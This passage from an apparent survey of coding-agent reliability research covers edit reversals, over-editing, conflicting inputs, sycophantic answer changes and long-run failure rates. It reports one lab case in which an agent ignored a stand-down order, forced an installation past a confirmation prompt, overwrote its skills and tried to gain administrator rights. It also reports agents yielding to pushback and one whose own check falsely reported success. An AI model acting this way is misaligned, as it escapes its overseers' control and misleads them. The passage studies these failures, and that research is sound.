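Rollback also counts sound revisions, such as removing a helper function that made the code harder to follow. The printed formula identifies an element by its type, name and signature, so renaming a function that the agent created, or giving it another parameter, counts as deleting one element and adding another. The researchers used software that can recognize renames, but the formula does not use its matches. In some of GPT-5.4's 13 rollbacks, the agent may only have chosen a better name.

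The signals miss reversals inside a function. In the date example, the agent kept switching between day-first and month-first formats, but the same function existed throughout, so rollback and reimplementation would both be zero. Recurrence would be 100%, as it would for an agent that steadily improved that function.

Reimplementation is the best evidence of wasted work among the six, because when an agent adds back an element it deleted, either the deletion or the re-addition was probably a mistake. By that standard, GPT-5.4-mini clearly oscillated in the study. The Claude models almost never did, and their edits were mostly excessive rather than reversed.

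### Correct fixes that agents retract

Bug fixes, unlike refactoring, have a right answer to measure against. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) used this in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* to work out whether each edit brought an agent closer to a solution. They collected about 154,000 trajectories from 38 models. For the bug-fixing and feature-building benchmarks, they replayed each run's edits to rebuild the code after every step.

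At each step they compared the agent's changes with patches known to be correct. Most of these came from other successful runs, since 21 models had each attempted every task five times in the main experiment. If Fₜ is the set of changed lines in the agent's code at time t, and P is the set of changed lines in a correct patch, the solution distance is

D(t) = the minimum over all P of 1 − |Fₜ ∩ P| / |P|

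The distance is 1 before the agent has written any line of a known fix and 0 once its code contains a complete fix. Extra lines do not increase the distance. Backtracking at time t is the current distance, D(t), minus the lowest distance the run has reached so far. For example, if the only known fix has four changed lines, an agent that has written three of them is at distance 0.25. If it then removes two of those lines, the distance rises to 0.75 and backtracking is 0.5.

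In one run, Gemini 3 Flash was fixing a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Its first edit, 15% of the way through, exactly matched a fix that 22 successful runs had found. Nearly halfway through, it reverted that fix and replaced it with a more complicated condition that shared only one of the fix's 12 changed lines. It refined the replacement three more times, never returned to the first fix, and failed the task.

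A run by Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much the same up to the reversal, when both runs had gone from distance 0 to about 1. The runs differed only in what the agents did next. Gemini had fixed a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, and then deliberately restored the old code to investigate a test case that still looked wrong. This led it to an unrelated bug in the same file. It fixed that bug, put its first fix back and passed. The detour wasn't needed for the task, but it improved the software.

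Gupta and colleagues also count how often such reversals happen. Their rate is the share of edits that increased the distance, among all edits that changed it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects, and SWE-Bench Pro of 731 larger tasks:

| Model | Backtracking edits, SWE-bench Verified | Backtracking edits, SWE-Bench Pro | Solved, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
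| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 0.4% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 88.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 1.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 2.7% | 78.3% |

How often a model backtracks is a poor indicator of how good it is. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost the same share of tasks, although Gemini backtracked about ten times as often as GPT-5.4. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of still larger tasks, backtracking rates for 17 newer models ranged from 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.5.

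The lower rates on larger tasks don't necessarily mean fewer reversals. One reversal gives a rate of 33% in a small fix with three edits, but only 2% in a large patch with 50. The share of runs with at least one backtracking edit avoids this problem. On SWE-bench Verified, that share was 36% for Gemini 3 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.2-codex.

The rates in the table come only from successful runs, so they leave out runs like the Django one, where the agent permanently lost a correct fix. The distance also compares text, so an agent that abandons one correct fix halfway and writes a different one will appear to backtrack, even if the second is better. A separate count of explicit undo and revert commands gave similar figures, 14.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.7% for Opus 4.6, so line matching alone doesn't explain the backtracking in the replays.

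GPT-5.4 had by far the most rollbacks in the refactoring study but was among the models that backtracked least on bug fixes. The two studies used different harnesses and counted different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that how often an agent undoes its own work depends heavily on the task. An agent fixing a bug has tests that can show when it has finished, but an agent asked for more refactoring has no clear stopping point.

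### Unneeded edits that agents leave in

High churn suggests that an agent is doing needless work, but the number of changed lines doesn't show how much of a patch the task required. To measure this, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, split 7,660 successful patches by 18 models working in GitHub's Copilot CLI into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They reverted one block at a time and reran the task's tests. A block is needed if the tests fail without it, and a patch's necessity score is the fraction of its blocks that are needed.

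On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had. Most of what it added beyond the required code was tests (61%) and documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome. Counting only code blocks, an average of 11% of an agent's patch was unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' patches. The comparison reversed when Goel and colleagues also ran the code on extra inputs and compared its behavior with the developers' version. Agents went from having 2.3 points less unneeded code than developers to having 4.5 points more. That check may favor the developers, since it treats their patch as the reference. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are new features, agents and developers had about the same share of unneeded code.

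Large patches are therefore poor evidence of thrashing, but the unneeded code that remains isn't harmless. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they probed changed how the program behaved on some input.

Unneeded edits can also be a sign that an agent has undone too little. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) argue that agents try one idea after another and leave edits from failed ideas in the final patch. In their example, SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel on its third attempt. The patch changed 21 lines, but only three were needed, and those three matched the human fix. The other edits stayed because nothing prompted the agent to remove them once the tests passed.

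The TRIM method cleans up such patches after the run. It groups the agent's edits by the test runs that separate them, removes one whole group and checks whether the patch still works. If it does, the group stays out. TRIM then does the same with files and finally with single edits. Across four agent systems, this shortened patches by 17.9% to 32.9% with almost no loss of correctness.

Goel and colleagues seem to contradict this account. They traced each unneeded code block to the step that last wrote it and found that only 154 of 3,987 came from steps that explored, reproduced or probed the bug. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83%, and steps that revised it another 11%. Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies define their categories. Mathai and colleagues count a failed first attempt at a repair as a leftover of the search, but Goel and colleagues could class the step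 that wrote it as a fix. Neither result suggests that most of the unneeded code is forgotten debugging code.

Stopping the agent sooner would not help much either. When Goel and colleagues ended runs as soon as the agent's own tests passed, the necessity score rose only from 0.700 to 0.710, because most of the unneeded code was already there. Asking the agent to justify each change and drop the rest removed 36% of the unneeded code blocks and broke 1.8% of the patches. Removing every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's tests and the project's existing tests eliminated 67% of the unneeded blocks, but about 11% of the patches then failed the task. Cleanup carries the same risk as any other reversal, because tests that don't exercise a piece of code can't show that it matters.

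### Agents that undo each other's work

When several agents share a codebase, one may delete another's work and the other may restore it. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 tasks in which two agents receive separate requests for changes to a shared codebase. In 85 tasks, the requests call for edits to the same lines. These edits conflict if simply combined, but a careful solution can satisfy both requests. For example, one agent might have to tighten the rules for valid variable names while the other adds an option to accept names with dots. In the other 70, the agents have to change different pieces of code that must work together.

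In some settings, the agents took one or two turns each editing the same copy of the code. The researchers tracked the exact text of added lines and defined three measures. Survival is the share of the first agent's added lines that remain at the end. An overwrite is a handoff in which the receiving agent removes at least half of the lines the other agent added on the previous turn. A redo is a run in which one agent adds at least three lines, the other removes them, and they return on the next turn.

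With Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 79% of the first agent's lines survived and 23% of handoffs were overwrites when the requests clashed, compared with 95% and 5% when the requests were complementary. Overwrites usually hurt the first agent's task. In runs with one handoff, the first agent's request passed its tests 37% of the time after an overwrite and 73% otherwise. The second agent's success rate was about the same either way.

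Mediratta and colleagues found that showing agents the history of who had made which edits raised overwrites from 15% to 30% of handoffs and redos from 15% to 39% of the runs with two turns each. They had expected the history to make agents respect each other's work more. The transcripts suggest the increases occurred because agents that saw an edit attributed to someone else often judged it against their own request and replaced it as a failed attempt. Without the history, agents sometimes took the same code to be existing behavior and built on it. The history also made old versions easy to recover. Agents restored them with Git, the version-control system, in 31% of redos with the history and 7% without it.

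These rates don't show how often agents clash in practice, because the researchers chose tasks that would make them clash. The measure is also based only on text, so a rewrite that keeps the original function can count as an overwrite. The extra reversals did not clearly lower the success rate. When each agent had two turns, Opus 4.8 satisfied both clashing requests in 50% of tasks without the history and 46% with it, and both complementary requests in 80% without it and 86% with it.

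The effect of history is still surprising, because in the experiments on lost records, showing an agent its earlier call made it much less likely to repeat that call. The results may differ because a record of a call includes its result, while an edit history shows what changed but not why. If so, an agent that takes over after a context reset could make the same mistake with its predecessor's edits, and the handoff notes it receives should include the reason for each change.

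## Contradictory and misleading inputs

In the refactoring study, the user kept asking for more but never asked for the opposite. Real users sometimes take a request back, or edit the code in a way that works against the task they set. Tools can also return conflicting evidence, and an agent's standing instructions can require two incompatible things. There is good evidence that such contradictions make agents fail more often. There is much less evidence that they make agents go in circles, although an agent that always obeyed its latest input would change direction whenever its inputs did.

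### A user who reverses a request

Suppose a user asks an agent to change how dates are read from day first to month first, then changes their mind. The agent should restore the day-first code, keep any unrelated work it did in between, and disregard the month-first request. Undoing its own work here isn't thrashing, because the user asked for it. If the user only suggests the change and then rejects it, the agent should carry on as if the user had never mentioned it.

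*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which may be permanent. For example, an agent can restore a file but can't unsend an email. Before it follows an instruction that reverses an earlier request, the agent has to check what that request has already caused.

Models find it hard to ignore even a rejected suggestion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with Intent-Eval, a set of 414 tasks in tool use, programming, database queries and math. In one task, a user describes a purchase over several messages and says they want four bags. In one version the user then proposes two bags but drops the idea, so the total is still $300. In another the user goes ahead with the change, and the total becomes $150. A third version adds only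 neutral clarification about the number of bags. These are the averages for eight models:

| How the user presents the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with neutral clarification | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with an accepted change | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a rejected change | 47.4% |

Spreading the task over several messages lowers scores by far the most. Compared with neutral clarification, an accepted change lowers them by only 1.1 points and a rejected one by 3.6. The new errors often contained the rejected or replaced value, so models do seem to treat some of what a user only mentioned as still in effect. Some of the changes in score are unrelated to contradiction, though. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88% of the programming tasks both without an interruption and after an accepted change, but 58% after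 neutral clarification.

Old requirements can also remain in the work itself. In *GitHarness*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built seven-turn tasks in which users add, revise or withdraw requirements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better starting over from the current requirements than continuing with the full history in 11 of 15 comparisons, which covered three harnesses and five kinds of task.

Their own system saves the requirements and the work together after each successful turn. When the user changes something, a model picks the saved version that best fits the new requirements, and the agent continues from there. If the user returns to an earlier request, the harness can restore the matching version without running the agent. In two of the harnesses, the system solved 62% and 74% of bug-fixing tasks, compared with 61% and 68% for starting over and 56% and 67% for keeping the full history.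 The gains were larger on search tasks, where the system scored 56% and 58%, compared with 34% and 37% for keeping the full history.

Changes of mind are fairly rare in real coding sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of these sessions, classifies users as redirecting the goal midway in 4.6% of "vibe coding" sessions, in which people leave the coding to the agent, and in 8.0% of other sessions. Not all of these users will have reversed an earlier request.

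### A user who edits the shared work

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found that users edited the code themselves in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions. An agent should notice such an edit and work out what it was for. If the edit conflicts with the task, the agent should correct it, test the result and tell the user. It shouldn't revert the edit without examining it, or keep it just because the user wrote it.

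SWE-Touch, a framework Tan and colleagues released in August 2026, tests an extreme case in which a simulated user makes a wrong edit in the middle of a bug fix and is sure it is right. To find where an edit would matter, the researchers had three models attempt each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared which lines the models had changed or, failing that, read. A separate GPT-5.5 agent then wrote an edit near those lines based on a plausible mistake, such as a condition that is too narrow. The average edit changed seven lines.

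To be fully validated, an edit had to meet three conditions in the task's tests: the edit alone left the bug unfixed, the reference fix alone worked, and the two together failed. Edits for 150 tasks met all three. In another 42, the reference fix could not be applied cleanly after the edit, so the third condition went untested. The researchers kept these tasks because the agent never receives the reference fix. The remaining eight tasks had no usable edit, so the agent received only messages.

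The harness applies the edit when the agent first reads or changes the relevant code, and the simulated user sends a message defending it. As the agent continues to work on that code, the harness tries to apply the same edit up to two more times. The user's messages become firmer, and by the third the user insists that the agent stop reverting the edit. The harness applied the edit three times in 4,426 of the 5,399 scored runs and never in 346.

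| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with conflicting edits | Change in points | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | +2.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | +4.7 |
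| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | +9.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | +2.0 |

All nine models solved fewer tasks, losing 7.7 points on average. The two strongest lost less than two points each. Opus 4.8 partly avoided the effect because it often restored the file and rewrote the code so thoroughly that the harness could not apply the edit again.

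Controls show that the conflicting code caused most of the damage, rather than the interruption or the user's insistence. Helpful user edits changed the average for seven models by only 0.1 points, while conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points. In a smaller test with four models, messages without an edit changed the share of tasks solved by between −2.0 and +3.0 points. Edits without a message lowered it for every model, by 1.0 to 9.5 points.

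Allowing up to five deliveries instead of one increased MiniMax M2.7's loss from 12.0 to 16.5 points, but GPT-5.5's only from 3.0 to 3.5. On 25 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, where every delivery used a different edit, the average losses were 4.9 and 3.4 points, respectively. Those samples are too small to compare individual models.

To see how agents handled the edits, Tan and colleagues sampled ten runs per model, half of them failures where possible. The agent removed, replaced or worked against the last edit in 64 of the 90 runs (71%), but 18 of those 64 still failed. It kept or built on the edit in 25 runs, and the remaining run fit neither category. The 71% applies only to this sample, which overrepresents failures because most models failed far fewer than half of their tasks.

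A separate audit covered 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of them, the user's mistake was still active in the final code. The figure was above 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and both MiniMax models but 17.2% for Opus 4.8, which more often replaced the edit with a wrong fix of its own. Chance explains some of these failures. Based on the majority result of three runs, 215 combinations of model and task went from solved to failed when edits were introduced, but 71 went from failed to solved.

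An agent can reject a user's claim and still keep the user's code, as Opus 4.8 did while fixing a Django function that builds web forms. It took the user's messages for a prompt injection, text planted to hijack an agent, and ignored them. It then wrote the correct fix but never removed the user's block of code, so the final file contained the fix followed by three copies of the block. The agent's own check still reported success because the agent mistook the block's effect for the intended behavior.

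The three copies also affect how to read the delivery counts, which don't show how often the agent removed the edit and the user put it back. Three successful deliveries could mean that this happened twice, which would be a real oscillation in the code, but the harness can also stack a new copy of the edit on top of the old one.

### Tools that return conflicting evidence

Two test results may disagree because the code changed between them, one is out of date, or the test is unreliable. A good agent works out which version of the code each result describes and repeats the test if it can. If current sources still disagree, it looks for independent evidence or reports the conflict rather than acting on whichever result came last.

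Whether an agent recovers from bad evidence depends heavily on whether good evidence follows. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave agents questions to research in a Wikipedia-like environment and changed only what their tools returned. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. They measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match:

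| What the tools returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 44.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong passages throughout | 4.7 |
| Wrong but plausible passages throughout | 9.5 |
| Misleading evidence early, correct evidence available later | 39.1 |

Persistently wrong evidence was far worse than none. The model answered from memory when it had no evidence, but mostly failed to use what it knew when the evidence was wrong. GPT-4o scored 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with wrong passages throughout. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern with a calculator, solving 83% of math problems when the calculator worked, 52% with no feedback and 14% when the calculator kept returning misleading results.

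Only the last row of the table involves a contradiction between tool results, and there the agent recovered most of the loss. In the rows with wrong passages throughout, only the model's own memory contradicted the false evidence. This suggests that consistently false evidence is more dangerous to an agent than conflicting evidence that later results can resolve. But agents don't always recover from a conflict. In another test, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o handled a single bad result well.

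Simple defenses helped little. Prompting the agent to be skeptical brought modest gains, and checking the evidence with another search often left it to answer unaided. The models are old, and the scores cover only final answers, so we can't tell whether the agents wavered along the way.

Current models still struggle with outdated evidence. *SWE-Shift* (2026) is a benchmark in which the workspace changes during the task. In one group of tasks, agents receive evidence about a state that no longer exists and must get current evidence before they edit anything or accept the work as finished. All 17 systems, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored zero on this group. Strict grading may partly explain why every system scored zero.

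*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice a conflict before they act on it. Its 238 tasks cover three situations. In the first, a user may state a false fact, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and ask for an import tariff based on it. In the second, a customer's name may not match the account for their email address. In the third, an assistant may find both a current and an expired phone number for the same contact.

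None of the nine models did well on all three types of input. MiniMax-M3 correctly handled the most false facts (68%), Claude Haiku 4.5 the most mismatched identities (73%), and Gemini 3 Flash the most outdated records (80%). Gemini 3 Flash correctly handled only 7% of the false facts.

In one of the phone number tasks, the record marked the old number as not in use, and some models correctly concluded that it had expired. When the simulated user insisted on using it, GPT-5.1 was among those that gave in and passed the expired number to the tool. These models reversed a correct conclusion once and did not return to it. The user had supplied no new evidence, so a sound agent would have pointed to the record and asked for a working number. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often models reversed themselves like this.

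### Standing instructions that cannot both be followed

New evidence doesn't resolve a contradiction between standing instructions. A sound agent follows the instruction with more authority. If both have equal authority, it normally lets a specific prohibition override general encouragement. If the priority is still unclear, it asks which to follow before doing anything it can't undo. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to leave senders' names out of its email summaries and later asks who sent one of the emails. The question may be a deliberate exception or an oversight.

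Which of two conflicting instructions a model follows depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether they arrive in the same message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only how they delivered them. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When they arrived in separate messages, models followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. Context compression can merge separate messages into one summary, so it could change which instruction an agent follows partway through a run. The agent would then reverse course even though its instructions hadn't changed, but this is a conjecture.

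*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) uses logs, shell history and messages to reconstruct a case from a university lab in which an agent's instructions conflicted. The lab's main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The main agent's guidelines included instructions to ask first about anything it was uncertain of and to "be resourceful before asking", with neither ranked above the other.

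The main agent had recommended installing a developer tool immediately, but the reviewing agent objected and the lead researcher decided against it. The main agent acknowledged a message telling it to stand down. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded an article about the same tool for discussion. When the agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem, the researcher said "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started the installation at once.

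The agent's first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so it ran the command again with a setting that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 unwanted components and overwrote the registry of its 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide, failed to set up authentication, and finally tried a command that required administrator rights, but the system blocked it. Twelve minutes after the episode began, the researcher told the agent to stop, and it did.

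Cuadros and Maiga describe each step as a response to the failure of the one before, but their own list includes two steps that succeeded, the forced installation and the system-wide one. The agent therefore sought more privileges after success as well as failure. In their interpretation, the agent gave more weight to a general instruction to be resourceful than to a specific order not to install the tool. With a single case and no comparison, they can't tell whether the conflicting guidelines, the article or the ambiguous reply caused the behavior. The agent reversed an acknowledged decision once and then continued in the same direction, which is a different failure from oscillation.

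The stand-down existed only as text, which the agent could ignore. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared showing agents which steps were done, blocked or cancelled with enforcing those states in software. Agents that did not reason at each turn handled accurate information unreliably when it was only displayed. In a test based on an airline's rules, enforcement raised a 235-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a smaller agent that rarely broke the rules. When instructions are legitimately reversed, enforcement works only if somebody updates the recorded state.

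### Changing an answer under pressure

The oldest evidence on reversals comes from chat. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten language models classification questions and then challenged each answer once, with phrases such as "Are you sure?". The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points. Models already differed widely, with Claude 1.3 changing 62% of its answers and GPT-4 13%.

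A flip rate combines cases where a model gives up a correct answer with cases where it fixes a mistake. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, October 2026) separated the two using about 760,000 replayed conversations and eleven recent models. Each conversation contained a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback. A matched control asked for the answer again without the pushback, and the researchers subtracted the control's flip rate. The correction matters because some models change their answers without pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on long arithmetic problems.

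The arithmetic problems also showed whether a change was an improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. The gap was 51 percentage points when the user confidently stated the opposite. Its replies under pressure often included a new calculation, and most of those replies reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 changed right answers more often than wrong ones. When it showed no new work under the same pressure, it changed its answer 98% of the time. A model that often changes its answers may therefore be checking its work or giving in to the user.

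There is also no single ranking of how easily models give way. On moral questions, the ranking of models by how much they changed their answers when a user stated the opposite opinion had about zero correlation with the ranking when a user simply disputed the answer. Models also changed their answers far more on questions where those answers already varied. If the same holds for agents, contradiction should do most harm at close decisions, such as whether a newly failing test means that a change is wrong or just incomplete.

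Keeping the reasoning on record can make a model less likely to abandon its answer under pressure. Pressure raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its answer by 4 to 6 points when the transcript contained a full, correct calculation, and by 17 to 32 points when it contained only the result and verdict. A calculation with an error also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer, at least when the challenge didn't state an alternative. It was uncertain whether a correct calculation helped on new problems. An agent's notes on why it chose an approach could therefore prevent needless reversals, but they could also make it more likely to stick with a mistake.

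### Several reversals in one run

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, come closest to measuring oscillation. They challenged nine models eight times in a row on multiple-choice questions that each model had first answered correctly. The challenges included doubt, insults, claims of expertise and suggestions of a specific wrong answer.

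They count "oscillating" sequences, which change between right and wrong at least three times, separately from "double flips", which go from right to wrong, back to right and then to wrong again. A double flip also contains three changes, so the two categories belong together here:

| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Sequences with at least three changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 140 | 21% |
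| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 94 | 15% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 48 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 21 | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 8 | 1% |

The study describes Claude 4.5's count of oscillating sequences as nearly three times the next highest, but its own figures are 94 and 59, a ratio of 1.6. Models can switch repeatedly under sustained pressure, and some switch much more often than others. However, the study had no control without pushback, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The models also had no tools and no work to undo.

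Experiments closer to real agent work don't count repeated switches. In Intent-Eval's longer dialogues, the user proposes and rejects up to four changes to the same requirement. Accuracy tended to fall as the rejections accumulated, but Chen, Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer. Yang and colleagues also measured final success in their seven-turn tasks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts web agents with several updates in one run. In its retraction scenarios, the user starts with too many constraints and removes the extra ones, so the request never returns to an earlier version. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) adds requirements one after another. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) includes a simulated user who changes their mind, but it has only 11 tasks. The agent solved four of them with that user and three at baseline, too small a difference to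 interpret.

These studies don't show that contradictory inputs cause sustained oscillation in agents. Most measure a drop in success or a single reversal, and an agent can fail after a contradiction by sticking with the wrong side of it, as many did in SWE-Touch.

To test directly whether contradictory requests make an agent oscillate, a user could alternate several times between asking for month-first and day-first output from the date function, then stop changing the request. A control group of agents would receive the same number of messages without contradictions. Edits that follow each new request would count as obedience. The contradictions would count as a cause of oscillation only if the agent reversed itself more often than the user did, or kept switching after the user had stopped.

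## Declining reliability and goal drift over long runs

An agent with clear instructions and accurate tools can still fail because its run is long. Each step gives it another chance to make a mistake and adds to the history it reads before acting again. As tasks get longer, agents complete fewer of them, and some gradually stop pursuing the goal in their instructions.

### Success over many steps

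The simplest model assumes that the agent gets every step right with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the run. The chance of completing T steps is then pᵀ, a pattern known as geometric decay:

| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
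| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for H, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its per-step reliability to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a 693-step task, which is about ten times as long.

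Real agents don't fit these assumptions well. A coding agent can repair a mistake when a test fails, so p is better understood as the chance of avoiding a mistake that the agent never repairs. That chance may also change during the run. The hazard is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed before. Under pᵀ, it is always 1 − p. If the hazard rises instead, continuing becomes riskier the longer a run lasts, but if it falls, there is more reason to continue a run that has already gone a long time without failing.

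### Geometric decay in practice

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the model on nine language models, most of them old by now, in tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In three of the four kinds of task, the agent received a series of operations to carry out, such as edits to a short string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain of nodes, using a tool at each one to find the next. Across 10,664 trajectories, geometric decay fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of language model and task.

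Being the best of three simple shapes doesn't make it accurate, and it fits the hidden-chain task poorly. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain (Mittal writes eight), but none solved more than a third of the 16-step chains:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
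| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If p, the chance of success at each step, were constant, doubling the number of steps would square the overall success rate. Qwen2.5-72B's 87% at eight steps would become 76% at 16, but its actual rate was only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 also fell well below their predicted 45%. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at four, although pᵀ cannot increase with T. That rise may be due to chance, because each rate probably comes from only about 15 runs (all the rates are multiples of one fifteenth).

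Mittal also concludes that the hazard accelerates, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long trajectories to 44% in the last third. A rising hazard would contradict the geometric law, but these averages don't establish one. They appear to include steps after the first error, and the agents rarely recovered from an error. If mistakes are permanent and an agent has a constant 3% chance of making its first one at each of 30 steps, its average accuracy will be 85% over the first ten steps and 46% over the last ten. A test for a rising hazard must include only runs that are still free of errors at each step.

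The projections to longer tasks don't follow from the formula either. Mittal gives an average reliability of 61% per step and projects a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. The projections may be averages over many separate curves, some with per-step reliability close to 1. An average of geometric curves isn't geometric, because the weakest combinations of model and task fail early and the strongest account for most of the runs that still succeed at later steps.

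### Steps, context and earlier mistakes

Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. Mittal gave agents the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single message. Each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with the single message.

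This result is a good reason not to cut an agent's history in the hope of making it more reliable, and it agrees with other studies that found more failed and repeated calls after context compression. But it doesn't show that long contexts are harmless. Shortening the history also removed information, which could explain the steeper decline. In all three versions, the text also grew with the number of operations, so separating their effects would require an experiment that adds text without adding steps.

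Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used a chain of calculations to compare the effects of longer lists and longer requests. The prompt contains two lists of numbers, and at each step the model multiplies the previous result by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. When Qwen3-8B had to calculate 24 values, the share of runs in which it got them all right was 11.5 percentage points lower with lists of 48 entries than with lists of 24, although the longer lists added only 144 tokens. With the long lists, asking for 48 values instead of 24 lowered accuracy on the first 24 by just 1.3 points, which could be chance. For gpt-oss-20b, tested at lengths of 48 and 96, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and the longer request by 11.4. The shorter request also included an extra instruction, so the comparison between requests doesn't perfectly isolate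 the effect of length.

More text can therefore hurt performance even without more steps, at least when the model has to search that text. It may mainly affect information the model carries from one step to the next. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserted blocks of text impaired the model's running counter far more than its processing of the current step.

Wrong answers in a model's history can also make its later answers less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. By turn 100, accuracy had fallen even when all the earlier answers were right, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. Sinha and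 colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. Larger models were just as prone to it, but models that reason before they answer largely avoided it.

### A claim of faster decay

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, make the opposite claim to Mittal's geometric law. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, for 23,392 runs in total, and conclude that success falls faster than geometric decay predicts because errors persist. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. The table gives the average share of tasks solved with the basic harness, followed by scores from 0 to 1 that include credit for finished subtasks:

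| Time a person needs | Tasks solved | Software score | Web research score | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
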